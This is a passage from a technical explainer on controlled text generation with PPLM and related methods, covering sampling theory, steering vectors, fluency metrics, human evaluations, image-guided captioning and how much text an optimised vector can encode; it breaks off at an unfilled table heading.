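where ε is a step size and ξ is fresh random noise. Without the noise, y would simply climb to a peak of π. With it, y wanders and spends more time where π is high. Because steps of finite size introduce errors, the strict version adds an accept–reject test, named after Metropolis and Hastings. If moves in both directions are equally easy to propose, the sampler always accepts a move to a more probable point, and accepts a move to a point half as probable only half the time.

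PPLM also uses the gradient, but it adds no noise to the cache, takes 3 to 10 steps, and has no accept–reject test. Its only randomness comes from sampling tokens, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that it produces each text with the right frequency.

Even text samplers that add noise can fail to sample from their target distribution. In *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation*, Du, Amini and colleagues (2023) examined Langevin-based decoders such as COLD and MuCoLa, which optimise the text itself instead of the cache. They built a toy language model with a two-word vocabulary, small enough to compute the exact distribution. COLD's samples were far from it, and MuCoLa's came close for some step sizes but never matched it. In experiments on real text, samplers that they corrected with the accept–reject test generally produced more fluent text and followed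 the control condition better. This is indirect evidence about PPLM, but it suggests that the approximation reduces text quality.

A separate error comes from choosing one token at a time. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) gives a small example. A model writes three binary digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and exactly one digit must be 1. The valid texts are 001, 010 and 100, and each should have a probability of 1/3. A program that only rules out impossible digits at each step begins with 0 or 1 equally often. A text that begins with 1 can only become 100, so 100 gets 1/2 and the other two get 1/4 each. To correct this, the program would have to account for how many valid texts begin with each digit when it chooses the first one.

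PPLM looks ahead very little, since its word list scores the next word and its classifier scores the text with one further token. Sequential Monte Carlo, which *Sampling for Quality* (2026) applies to text generation with a reward, reduces the error this causes by running many partial texts side by side. It weights each text by how well it fits the target so far and, when the weights become too uneven, replaces low-weighted texts with copies of high-weighted ones. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) reports that closer approximations of the target are associated with better benchmark results.

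### The optimum of a penalised reward

For a reward r(x) on whole texts, the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence has an exact solution. Korbak and colleagues consider the objective E[r(x)] − β KL(π ‖ p), where π is the steered model's distribution over texts and β is the weight of the penalty. Its maximum is

π*(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

If the reward is log p(a | x) and β is 1, this is exactly p(x | a). A smaller β raises the attribute score to a higher power, so β = 0.01 gives p(x) p(a | x)^100. In the earlier table of potato texts, a string of unconnected science words had a share below 1/100,000. Raising the attribute score to the power of 100 increases that string's share to about 12 per cent. The report on nutrition research has nearly all the rest, and the recipe has almost none.

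PPLM's λ differs slightly from β because PPLM's penalty compares next-token distributions and its word-list score is not an average over whole texts. But the calculation again indicates that fully optimising PPLM's objective would allow very strong steering.

Korbak and colleagues class PPLM among the methods that simulate such a target while generating text. They distinguish between choosing the wrong target and failing to reach the right one, and PPLM's word list involves both. Taken literally, its attribute is "the next word is on the list", so exact sampling under that condition would produce a listed word every time. But the user wants a passage with a listed word somewhere in it, and stopping far short of the optimum gets closer to that than exact optimisation would.

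### What perplexity misses

In the sentiment experiment, the human fluency rating was 0.75 points lower for single steered samples than for unsteered text, but perplexity was almost the same, at 41.8 and 42.1 respectively. Filtering and reranking improved the rating but raised perplexity to 46.6. A version of GPT-2 trained with reinforcement learning for positivity had a perplexity of 217, yet annotators rated its fluency at 3.31, higher than the single steered samples.

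Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) tested this on a larger scale in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*. They used four models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. They steered the models towards 60 concepts by prompting, LoRA fine-tuning and three kinds of activation steering. A separate language model rated fluency from 0 to 2, and its ratings agreed substantially with human ratings of about 1,200 texts. Across 48 combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between perplexity and rated fluency was zero.

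Their examples show that perplexity can both overestimate and underestimate fluency. Steering a model towards carrots produced "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over, which is easy to predict and therefore has low perplexity. Fine-tuning produced a line about fabric rustling "like the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer", which reads well but is hard to predict. The ratio of distinct words to total words, which is the single-word part of PPLM's repetition filter, had a correlation of 0.81 with fluency. Macocco and colleagues doubt that this ratio would work as well for future methods whose damage is subtler than repetition.

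Lorandi and Belz (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, score PPLM and eleven other systems with a likelihood corrected for text length and for how common each word is, so that rare words do not count against a text. Repetition can still inflate the score, since a rare word that has become predictable scores very well. They also report distinct n-grams, which reveal such cases.

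Standard tests miss other failures. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that coherence broke down under steering in ways that drops in fluency or knowledge scores did not predict. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tracked length as well as likelihood. When one method steered for compassion, its answers grew from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at high strength, which a per-token average would not show.

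### How fluency depends on steering strength

Most recent research on this trade-off concerns steering vectors, which are added to the hidden states at a chosen strength. A typical steering vector is the average difference between hidden states from texts with and without an attribute. Unlike PPLM's offset, it stays the same for every token, so the exact numbers from this research do not apply to PPLM.

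*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives the effect mathematically for a simplified model. For small strengths α, the loss on ordinary text increases in proportion to α², so weak steering barely raises the loss, but doubling the strength quadruples the increase. The three-word example behaves the same way. Half the step raises "atom" to 0.317, about half the gain of the full step, but the KL divergence is a quarter as large (0.005 instead of 0.020).

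As steering strength increases, the presence of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve, rising fastest at intermediate strengths. The probabilities of most words related to the concept rise and then fall, as a few words take up most of the probability. At very large strengths, the model's final normalisation step leaves little except the direction of the steering vector, so the output no longer depends on the prompt. The loss then levels off because the output cannot get any less relevant.

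Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the predicted patterns in eleven real models, with some exceptions where punctuation marks dominated instead of words related to the concept. They recommend first finding the steering strength at which the output collapses, then searching below that strength for the strongest effect with an acceptable loss.

That limit depends on the attribute. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), a model was steered to ask particular types of question. Quality declined at lower steering strengths for two of the types than for the others, possibly because the unsteered model seldom asks such questions and has to move further from its normal behaviour. *Steering at the Source* found that inducing an extreme personality caused earlier and steeper collapse than suppressing one.

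Macocco and colleagues found that steering that successfully added a concept to a base model also made its text considerably less fluent, largely because it became repetitive. Models trained to follow instructions stayed fluent mainly because the steering barely affected them. Results for prompting suggest that a model can be controlled without this loss. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports an average coherence score of 49.3 for steering and about 88 for prompting.

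### Keeping activations close to normal

A common explanation for the damage is that steering pushes activations out of the small, curved region of vector space that ordinary text occupies. Later layers learned to process vectors inside this region, and their output becomes less reliable outside it. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models the decline in quality as a function of distance from the region. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) also supports this explanation. In its comparison, moving activations in a straight line took the model's predictions far from the intended distributions, while following the curve of the region kept them much closer.

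The simplest ways to keep steered text fluent limit how much steering changes each vector. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) rescales each steered vector to its original length and restricts how far it can extend in the steering direction. It also lowers the probability of words that have already appeared.

Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, set the steering strength separately for each token and layer. They first collect activations from prompts that already elicit the desired behaviour. They then measure how far a new activation is from this group using Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where the group varies little. The method uses the greatest strength that keeps the activation within the distance that covers 95 per cent of the group. This condition is a quadratic equation in the strength, so the method can solve it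 without a search.

In free-text tests on six models, the method by Vogels and colleagues corrected an average of 43 to 64 per cent of the answers that lacked the wanted behaviour, compared with 26 to 41 per cent for a fixed strength of 1. Its perplexity was slightly higher on all six. A competing method with adaptive strength but no such limit collapsed on one test with Gemma-2-2B, correcting 1 per cent of answers at a perplexity of 18.1, while their method corrected 92 per cent at 7.9. Perplexity was their only measure of text quality, so the small differences are weak evidence about fluency, though the collapse was also obvious from the text.

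Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, repair the activation after steering it. They trained a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise, on one billion activations from ordinary web text. They add noise to a steered activation and let the diffusion model remove it in 20 steps, which brings the activation back towards the normal region while preserving most of its meaning. With an 8-billion-weight Llama model, the repaired text was more fluent at the same strength of effect. In one example, the repair turned a text stuck in a loop about "the determination of the method" into a complete sentence about official testing methods.

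Repairing activations with a diffusion model is far more complex than PPLM's safeguards. The diffusion model for the 8-billion-weight Llama has 3.4 billion weights and handles each token's activation separately at a single layer. PPLM changes keys and values at every layer and for several tokens at once, so a similar repair would need a model of the whole cache. Such a model could address a weakness of the KL penalty, which compares only the next token's probabilities. A change to the cache may barely affect the next token but still disrupt later ones, because their queries attend differently to the edited tokens.

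## Where the steering signal comes from and how well it works

PPLM's gradient steps push the text towards whatever the attribute model scores highly, so the choice of attribute model matters as much as the method of updating the cache. Later researchers replaced PPLM's word lists and small classifiers with a network that compares text with images.

### Word lists

A word list requires no training. Dathathri and colleagues took lists for seven topics from an educational website, including 18 words for space ("planet", "orbit", "comet") and 48 for science. In symbols, the score for a list is

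S = log P, where P = Σ p(w) over all listed words w

As the three-word example illustrated, a word benefits when its row in the final matrix overlaps with a target word's row, so steering can also raise words that are not on the list. With W_w for the row of word w and o for the model's output vector, the gradient for a whole list is

∂S/∂o = Σ_listed (p(w)/P) W_w − Σ_all p(w) W_w

The first sum is the average row of the listed words and the second is the average row of the whole vocabulary, both weighted by probability. Moving o along the difference raises the logit of any word whose row points in a similar direction. Words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar rows, so the unlisted words whose logits rise are often related to the topic.

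Because each word influences the update in proportion to its share p(w)/P, likely words can outweigh rare ones. For example, if "sport" has a probability of 0.001 and "classify" has 0.00001, "sport" has 100 times as much influence on the update's direction. The ICLR Blog Track team tested the list "sport", "classify", "representation" and "instance", and most of the generated text was about sport. They then gave each word a weight v_w, changing the score to log Σ v_w p(w). In the example above, weighting "classify" 100 times as heavily as "sport" would make the two words equally influential. Larger weights on the rare words moved the team's samples closer to technical writing, though they judged this only by reading examples.

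Many of the listed words also have meanings outside the topic. The legal list contains "will", "party" and "state", and the computer list contains "home" and "key". One text steered towards the military discussed people's contributions to society and ended with "we have to fight with each other and our enemy". It contained two listed words but was not about the armed forces.

For narrow subjects, the ICLR Blog Track team found that an ordinary prompt worked better than a word list. Without a prompt, a list of 50 machine-learning terms produced vaguely technical text. The sentence "The model is trained on the Iris dataset" produced text about machine learning without a list. Similarly, a list of question words and a question mark never produced a question, but starting the text with "What" and listing only the question mark often did.

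The same team tried to make GPT-2 write more simply by steering it towards the 1,000 most common English words. The share of words from that list rose from 61 to 79 per cent, but only two of four readability measures improved, and the other two got worse. The list contained only lower-case forms, so at a large step size GPT-2 began sentences with lower-case letters. The steering raised the score, but the score was a poor measure of the simple writing the team wanted.

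### Classifiers on averaged hidden states

Sentiment is hard to capture in a word list, because it depends on more than which words a sentence contains. Dathathri and colleagues therefore trained a single-layer classifier. Its input is the average of GPT-2's final hidden states over all tokens in the text, a vector of 1,024 numbers. Each class has 1,024 weights and one constant, so the five classes, from very negative to very positive, have about 5,000 parameters in total. They trained the classifier on labelled sentences from film reviews, but it also steered texts that began with "The potato" or "The country".

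To choose the next token, the program must determine how each option would affect the classifier's score. But as with ratings of finished answers, backpropagation cannot pass through the random draw of that token. REINFORCE gets around this by drawing many tokens and estimating the gradient from their scores. The Gumbel-softmax trick instead replaces the draw with a smooth approximation that includes random noise. Dathathri and colleagues decided against both because they would slow convergence.

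This is why PPLM feeds the model an average of the possible next tokens instead. If E(w) is the embedding of word w and p̃ is the steered next-token distribution, the mixed embedding is

ē = Σ p̃(w) E(w)

The model processes ē as if it were the next token, and the classifier scores the average hidden state that results. Every operation is now differentiable. If G is the gradient of the score with respect to ē, the gradient for a word's logit u_w is

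∂S/∂u_w = p̃(w) (E(w) − ē) · G

This has the same form as the earlier formula for attention scores. A word's logit rises if its embedding is better for the score than the current average embedding, and probable words have more influence than improbable ones.

The mixed embedding gives a biased estimate, as Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge, because a network's output for an average input usually differs from its average output. Suppose two equally likely words have the embeddings −1 and 1, and the network squares its input. Either word gives an output of 1, but their average embedding, 0, gives an output of 0. The bias shrinks as the distribution concentrates on one word. It is largest when the probability is spread across very different words, which is also when steering can change the text most.

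### The human evaluation

Dathathri and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 in four conditions, with gradient steering and reranking each switched on or off. For topics, they generated three samples for every combination of seven word lists and 20 openings such as "In summary" and "The issue focused on", or 420 samples per condition. For sentiment, they used 15 openings and two targets, very positive and very negative, or 90 samples per condition.

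Nine professional annotators from outside the research team judged the results. They saw two samples from different conditions in random order, without knowing which method had produced them, and decided which fitted the attribute better. They could also answer "both" or "neither". Three annotators judged each pair, and the majority determined the result. Annotators also rated the fluency of each sample from 1 to 5. Comparing the four conditions took 7,560 annotations for topics and 1,620 for sentiment.

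| Condition | Topic achieved | Fluency, topic | Sentiment achieved | Fluency, sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Reranking only | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Gradients only | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Gradients and reranking | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

For topics, nearly all the improvement came from the gradients. Without steering, GPT-2 seldom writes about the chosen topic after an opening like "In summary", so reranking has few good samples to choose from. The word list also ranks finished texts poorly. The program kept the three highest-ranked samples from each batch of ten. Given how often GPT-2 wrote about each topic without steering, a perfect ranking would have put about a third of the kept samples on topic. Reranking by word list put less than half that many on topic.

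For sentiment, by contrast, gradients alone did no better than reranking alone, and they reduced fluency while reranking did not. Gradients scored 39.6 per cent and reranking 41.5 per cent, a difference of about five of the 270 majority votes behind each figure. Reranking had an advantage here that it lacked with topics, because the program kept only the best sample from each batch of ten.

With sentiment, as with topics, gradients helped most when the unsteered model rarely produced the attribute. Gradients alone raised the success rate for positive text from 3.7 to 41.5 per cent, but for negative text only from 34.8 to 37.8 per cent. Reranking alone reached 28.1 per cent for positive text and 54.8 per cent for negative text.

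Combining the two methods worked much better than either alone, with 74.8 per cent for positive and 72.6 per cent for negative text. Gradients make suitable samples more common, and reranking then discards the failures. The benefit of combining them is clearer with a third classifier, for clickbait headlines. Gradients alone scored 33.3 per cent, slightly below the 36.3 per cent of unsteered text, and reranking alone scored 48.9 per cent. Together they reached 60.7 per cent, with a fluency score of 2.97, compared with 3.46 for unsteered text.

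All these percentages depend partly on the other sample in each pair. A mildly positive text may look neutral beside a very positive one, which could explain why annotators found so little positive text in the unsteered condition. Dathathri and colleagues also applied a separate classifier trained on a different set of film reviews. It assigned the target sentiment to 52.2 per cent of unsteered samples, 62.2 per cent with reranking, 64.4 per cent with gradients and 78.8 per cent with both. The conditions rank in nearly the same order, but the total gain is about 27 percentage points instead of 54.

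### Two doubtful figures

The results for individual topics contain an apparent error. For gradients without reranking, the detailed table in the paper by Dathathri and colleagues gives these rates:

| Topic | Gradients only | Gradients and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 71.7% | 69.4% |
| Religion | 56.9% | 54.2% |
| Science | 49.4% | 61.7% |
| Legal | 28.9% | 40.6% |
| Military | 18.9% | 27.2% |
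| Computers | 5.8% | 64.4% |
| Space | 4.7% | 45.0% |

The seven figures for gradients alone average 33.8 per cent, well below the reported 46.9. In the other three conditions, the averages match the reported totals to within 0.3 points. If the figures for computers and space have misplaced decimal points and should be roughly 58 and 47 per cent, the average becomes about 47 per cent.

The vote counts support this reading. Each condition has 60 samples per topic, and each sample appears in three pairings, giving 180 votes. No whole number of votes out of 180 rounds to 4.7 or 5.8 per cent, but 84 votes give 46.7 per cent and 104 give 57.8. Reranking also could not explain the jumps in the last two rows if the lower figures were correct. If only 5.8 per cent of samples were on topic, picking the best three of every ten would raise that to at most about 19 per cent, far below 64.4.

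The headline average of 46.9 per cent therefore looks sound, but the corrected figures don't support the paper's statement that computers and space are harder to control than religion, science and politics. In those figures, the military and law are the hardest topics, and computers are the second easiest after politics.

### Comparison with other methods

Dathathri and colleagues compared PPLM, with gradients and reranking, against three other methods. The first, CTRL, is a language model with 1.6 billion weights, trained from the start on texts labelled with about 50 control codes. To request a positive text, for example, the user begins with a code for reviews and a rating of 5.0. The second, weighted decoding, changes the next-token probabilities directly, without changing the cache. The third is a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned by reinforcement learning to write positive text.

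| Competing method | Topic: competitor | Topic: PPLM | Sentiment: competitor | Sentiment: PPLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | 50.0% | 56.0% | 76.7% | 70.0% |
| Weighted decoding | 35.7% | 47.8% | 18.9% | 61.1% |
| GPT-2 with reinforcement learning | Not tested | Not tested | 13.3% (positive only) | 84.4% (positive only) |

PPLM's percentages vary between rows because annotators compared it with a different method each time. The comparison with CTRL covers only five topics, since CTRL had no matching code for space or the military.

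PPLM and CTRL performed about equally well, but PPLM had the advantage of choosing from a batch of ten samples, whereas CTRL's nearly deterministic decoding produced only one per opening. In the four-way test, PPLM's single samples had the right sentiment only 39.6 per cent of the time, far less often than CTRL's. The comparison was also small, with 100 CTRL samples for topics and 30 for sentiment, so CTRL's lead of 6.7 percentage points on sentiment amounts to two samples. However, PPLM used a model less than a quarter of CTRL's size, and a user can add a new attribute to PPLM without training a new language model.

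The result for reinforcement learning is uncertain, because the main table gives 13.3 per cent and the detailed table gives 26.7, twice as much. The main figure may be an average over both sentiments, although the model was tuned and tested only for positive text. Both figures are far below PPLM's 84.4 per cent. However, the separate classifier labelled 77.8 per cent of the reinforcement-learning model's texts as positive, so its labels differed sharply from the annotators'.

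Weighted decoding is the most informative comparison because it uses the same attribute models without editing the cache. For topics, it multiplies the probability of every listed word by 11 and then normalises. This leaves the odds between any two unlisted words unchanged, so unlike PPLM it cannot favour related words that are not on the list. Dathathri and colleagues cite its lower score as evidence that shifting the hidden representation works better than reweighting the output.

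Not every topic supports that conclusion. Weighted decoding scored 63.3 per cent on law and 33.3 on the military, compared with 40.6 and 27.2 for PPLM in the four-way test. The pairings differed, so these numbers are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that promoting words directly is sometimes enough.

For sentiment, weighted decoding multiplies each word's probability by the classifier's score for the text with that word added. It did no better than unsteered GPT-2. A likely reason is that the classifier averages hidden states over the whole text. In a text of 30 tokens, a new word's hidden state makes up only a thirtieth of the average, so the score is nearly the same whichever word comes next. PPLM normalises its gradient, so even a tiny difference produces a full-length step. The version of weighted decoding tested had no comparable strength setting for sentiment, and Dathathri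 and colleagues describe it as a weak baseline.

### Removing toxicity

PPLM can also steer away from an attribute by reversing its gradient. Dathathri and colleagues trained a one-layer classifier on online comments labelled for toxicity and used it to make GPT-2's output less offensive. Four volunteers marked each text as toxic or not, reading 50 unsteered and 50 steered texts per prompt. PPLM did not rerank its samples in this test, so any change came from the gradients.

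Ten of the prompts were adversarial triggers, nearly meaningless strings that a search program had optimised to make GPT-2 write racist text. Toxic texts fell from 318 to 23 out of 500, or from 63.6 to 4.6 per cent. The reduction was large for every trigger, with the least successful case falling from 64 to 12 per cent.

The other three prompts were just the names of ethnic or religious groups. Toxicity fell from 10 to 6 per cent for one and from 12 to 4 per cent for another, but rose from 8 to 10 per cent for the third. None of these changes was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Across all three prompts, the number of toxic texts fell from 15 to 10 out of 150, so the test was too small to show whether PPLM helps with ordinary prompts.

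Steering may have worked against adversarial triggers simply because it changed the cache, rather than because the toxicity signal was good. A search program had tuned each trigger to the unedited model, so many changes to the cache might disrupt it. A test with random changes of the same size would have shown how much the classifier's direction mattered, but the published results compare only steered and unsteered text. Dathathri and colleagues also point out that reversing the sign of the gradient could make a model more toxic.

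### Combining attributes

Several attribute models can steer the same text. If the attributes a₁ and a₂ are independent once the text is known, Bayes' rule gives

p(x | a₁, a₂) ∝ p(x) p(a₁ | x) p(a₂ | x)

The logarithms of the attribute scores can be added together, and so can their gradients. The user can therefore combine word lists and classifiers without training anything on texts that have all the attributes.

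The attributes then share a limited amount of change. With PPLM's classifiers, for example, the total step has a fixed length. If four gradients of equal size point in perpendicular directions, each moves the cache only half as far as it would alone. Gradients that point in opposite directions cancel. A larger step restores the strength of each attribute but moves the cache further from its normal state.

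Dathathri and colleagues combined word lists for winter, politics and the kitchen with the positive sentiment classifier. The resulting text began with Vladimir Putin signing a law on state oil companies, then jumped to frozen food that "will melt in your mouth". It showed all four attributes, but one after another instead of in a single coherent passage. A story about politics and space worked better. In it, a poor man leaves his land to live freely among the stars. Uber concedes that coherence suffers somewhat when the model merges topics. The evidence for combined attributes consists of selected samples, with no human ratings.

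### An image as the signal

The attribute model can also judge how well text matches something else, such as an image. In *ZeroCap*, Tewel, Shalev and colleagues (2021) steered GPT-2 to describe images, although GPT-2 had never processed one. The steering signal came from CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the web. CLIP turns an image and a sentence into two vectors and measures how similar they are.

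ZeroCap starts with a prompt such as "Image of a" and chooses each token as follows:

1. GPT-2 computes its next-token distribution, and the program takes the 512 most probable tokens.
2. The program appends each candidate to the caption so far, and CLIP compares the 512 resulting texts with the image.
3. A softmax turns the similarities, divided by 0.01, into a target distribution. At this setting, a similarity advantage of 0.02 makes a token about seven times as likely as its rival.
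4. The program adjusts the cached keys and values in five gradient steps, so that GPT-2's distribution moves closer to the target.

The loss in the last step is the cross-entropy between the two distributions, which is lowest when they match. A second cross-entropy term, weighted by λ = 0.2, keeps the new distribution close to the original, as the KL penalty does in PPLM.

Unlike PPLM, this design does not need the steering signal to come from a differentiable model. The gradient passes through GPT-2 but not through CLIP, whose similarities enter the loss as fixed numbers, so any system that can rank candidate texts could supply the signal. However, that system has to score hundreds of candidates for every token, while PPLM's mixed embedding needs only one evaluation.

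Judging one token at a time made the program less likely to produce words that GPT-2 splits into pieces. "Zebra" consists of the tokens "zeb" and "ra", and the program tended not to choose "zeb", so it described zebras as striped animals. Tewel and colleagues reduced this problem with beam search, which keeps several partial captions and compares them as they grow.

They compared ZeroCap with three captioning systems trained on human descriptions, using images from COCO, a standard captioning dataset:

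| Measure | ZeroCap | Three supervised systems |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the image, by CLIP | 0.87 | 0.77 to 0.78 |
| Similarity to human captions, by CLIP | 0.79 | 0.81 to 0.83 |
| CIDEr, overlap of wording with human captions | 14.6 | 108 to 141 |
| Different words used | 8,681 | 1,125 to 2,464 |

ZeroCap won clearly on the score it had optimised, which shows that the steering worked. This is only weak evidence that its captions were better, because ZeroCap may exploit CLIP's errors as well as what CLIP gets right. CIDEr favours the supervised systems, which had learned the expected phrasing from captions by the same group of annotators who wrote the reference captions. When CLIP compared the captions with the human ones instead of the image, ZeroCap fell slightly behind.

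Some captions show both the strengths and risks of this approach. For an image that a supervised system described as a tray of food, ZeroCap wrote "A flight meal being served on the Boeing 707". "Flight meal" is a better description, but a picture of a meal may not reveal the type of aircraft.

A vector signal can also express requests that would be hard to write as a list or a class. Tewel and colleagues subtracted CLIP's vector for the American flag from its vector for a picture of Barack Obama and added the vector for the German flag. Steering towards the result produced "Angela Merkel". On 320 such puzzles about countries, capitals, foods, leaders and companies, the correct word was among the first five words about 30 per cent of the time. A version of GPT-2 fine-tuned to caption images from CLIP vectors scored 24 per cent for leaders and 5 per cent or less in each of the other four categories.

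### The same signal without gradients

If CLIP has already scored every candidate, the program could simply use those scores to choose a token. Su, Lan and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Can See*, did this with a method called MAGIC. For each of the model's k most probable next tokens, they compute

(1 − α) × model probability − α × similarity to earlier tokens + β × CLIP score

and choose the token with the highest total. The middle term discourages repetition by comparing the candidate's hidden state with those of earlier tokens. The CLIP score is a softmax over the candidates' similarities to the image. For COCO, the settings were k = 45, α = 0.1 and β = 2. The cache stays as the model computed it, and no backward pass takes place.

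On the same hardware, MAGIC was 26.6 times as fast as ZeroCap. It also had higher CIDEr scores, with 49.3 against 34.5 on COCO and 20.4 against 16.8 on Flickr30k, another captioning dataset. The same search without CLIP scored only 7.7 on COCO, so most of MAGIC's score came from the image signal. Adding CLIP roughly halved the search's speed, a small slowdown compared with that from ZeroCap's gradient steps.

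Both methods in this comparison used a GPT-2 that Su and colleagues had fine-tuned on the text of the training captions, without their images. This fine-tuning probably explains much of the rise in ZeroCap's CIDEr score from 14.6 in the original experiment to 34.5, since the model had now learned how captions are usually worded. Supervised systems still scored 113 or more.

MAGIC is a form of weighted decoding, the approach that PPLM had beaten in 2019. Its success suggests that PPLM's earlier win came partly from a weak baseline and partly from the advantages of editing the cache. Unlike PPLM's sentiment baseline, MAGIC has an adjustable weight β, which Su and colleagues tuned on validation data. CLIP also scores whole candidate captions, which are short enough for one word to change the score noticeably. However, MAGIC can choose only among tokens to which the model already gives high probability,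 and because it does not edit the cache, it affects later predictions only through the words it chooses.

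## Where the vector is placed and how much it can change

PPLM edits keys and values at every layer, but the same kind of gradient can adjust a vector at a single point in the network. The vector's position determines which later computations it affects, and therefore how much it can change the frozen model's output.

### Four insertion points

The smallest GPT-2, with 117 million weights, has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers. In that model the options compare as follows:

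| Insertion point | Numbers to optimise per position | How the change reaches later tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt at the embedding layer | 768 | The model computes keys and values from it at every layer |
| Keys and values at every layer | 18,432 | Later tokens attend to them directly |
| Offset to a hidden state at one layer | 768 | Through the keys and values of the layers above |
| Offset after the last layer | 768 | Only through the tokens the program draws |

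A prefix can do anything a soft prompt of the same length can do, because one can run the soft prompt through the model and use the resulting keys and values as the prefix. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) points out that the reverse is not true, because some prefixes do not correspond to any input vector. The difference matters in practice, since performance dropped significantly when Li and Liang trained vectors at the embedding layer only. Performance also fell when they put the trained vectors between the input and the output instead of in front of both. Vectors in the middle cannot influence how the model processes the input, because tokens attend only to earlier positions.

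### Making a frozen model reproduce a sentence

One way to measure how much a vector can change a frozen model's output is to pick a sentence, optimise the vector to maximise that sentence's probability, and then let the model generate. If the model reproduces the sentence word for word, the vector has full control over that output.

Subramani, Bowman and Cho (2019), in *Can Unconditional Language Models Recover Arbitrary Sentences?*, ran this test on LSTMs, older networks that store the past in a fixed-size state instead of a key-value cache. Their largest model had two layers of 1,024 units and was trained on 50 million news sentences. Each layer has two state vectors, so the model's full state contains 4,096 numbers. They added one optimised vector of that size to the state at every step. The model then reproduced 99.0 per cent of the tokens in 100 sentences it had not seen in training.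 It reproduced 75.0 per cent with a vector of 2,048 numbers and 51.5 per cent with a vector of 512.

These figures are lower bounds, because the optimiser may have missed a vector that exists. Adam, the usual optimiser for neural networks, recovered almost nothing at the settings tried, so the experiments used a slower method, nonlinear conjugate gradient.

Transformers turned out to be easier. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, repeated the test on the 117-million-weight GPT-2, this time with Adam and at most 500 steps. They used 256 sentences from film dialogue, books, news and Wikipedia. To score the results they used BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share and reaches 100 when they match. Each vector had 768 numbers, and the layers are numbered from 0 to 11:

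| Where the vector is added | At which tokens | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | All | 34.0 |
| Layer 0, after self-attention | All | 33.3 |
| Layer 0, after the feed-forward network | All | 97.7 |
| Layer 6, after self-attention | All | 100.0 |
| Layer 6, after self-attention | First only | 99.8 |
| Layer 11, after self-attention | All | 86.0 |
| Layer 11, after the feed-forward network | All | 6.3 |
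| Just before the output matrix | All | 6.7 |

A vector added only once can score 99.8 because its effect persists in the cache. Adding it to the first token at layer 6 changes the keys and values that layers 7 to 11 compute for that token. The 768 optimised numbers therefore determine 7,680 cached ones, which every later token in the sentence attends to.

The offset fails at the output because it adds the same amounts to the logits at every step. If W is the output matrix, o the model's final vector and z the offset, the logits are W(o + z) = Wo + Wz, where Wz is fixed. A sentence needs one word at the second step and a different one at the third, but a fixed adjustment favours both words at both steps. Moving the offset to just before the last feed-forward network raises BLEU from 6.3 to 86.0, although no keys or values are computed after either position. That network is nonlinear, so the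 same offset affects different tokens differently. The limit also disappears if each token has its own final-layer vector, as in LatentSeek.

Subramani and colleagues suspect that adding the vector to the embeddings works badly because that layer captures only low-level information. But when they placed one optimised vector in front of the sentence as a soft prompt, instead of adding it to every token's embedding, BLEU on the book sentences was 81.7. Ten such vectors reached 98.7, and fifty did no better. Much of the failure at the embeddings therefore seems to come from adding the same offset to every word, which distorts the model's input, rather than from the layer itself.

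Many different vectors produce the same sentence. For 63 of 64 book sentences, optimisation recovered the sentence perfectly from all eight random starting points, and the average of the eight vectors scored 99.4. In two examples, points on the line between the vectors of two different sentences also gave well-formed text, which changed gradually from one sentence to the other. But when Subramani and colleagues drew 24 random vectors with the same mean and variance as the optimised ones, only five produced complete sentences.

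The term "steering vector" also comes from this research. The retrospective *Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026) gives the original definition, under which a vector is a steering vector for a text only if adding it makes the model generate exactly that text. Researchers now mostly use the term more loosely, for vectors that push the model towards a concept or attribute.

### What random strings show

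When the model recovers a sentence perfectly, the vector might store the sentence token by token, or it might supply just enough information for the model to pick out a sentence to which it already assigns a relatively high probability. Testing with random strings can distinguish these explanations, because what the model has learned about English doesn't help it predict them.

For the LSTM, the team built 50 strings by drawing each token uniformly at random from the 20,234 in the vocabulary. Subramani reports that recovery was nearly perfect for strings of up to 28 tokens, then dropped quickly. This suggests that the vector can store a limited amount of arbitrary content.

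A rough calculation shows how much the language model contributes. A random token carries log₂ 20,234 ≈ 14.3 bits, so 28 of them carry about 400 bits. The LSTM's perplexity on ordinary news was 48.9, or about 5.6 bits per token. At that rate, 400 bits would encode roughly 70 tokens of news.

In the GPT-2 experiment, recovery was best for sentences from books, worse for the same sentences with their tokens shuffled, and worst for random tokens. Shuffling keeps a sentence's tokens but destroys their order, so what the model has learned about word order accounts for part of the difference.

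### How much text one vector can hold

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) extended the test to newer models. They optimised one soft-prompt vector per text and looked for the greatest text length at which the model still predicted 99 per cent of the tokens correctly. They also measured information gain, the number of bits by which the vector reduces the model's total uncertainty about the text.

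| Model | Tokens of book text | Tokens of random words | Information gain, books | Information gain, random words |
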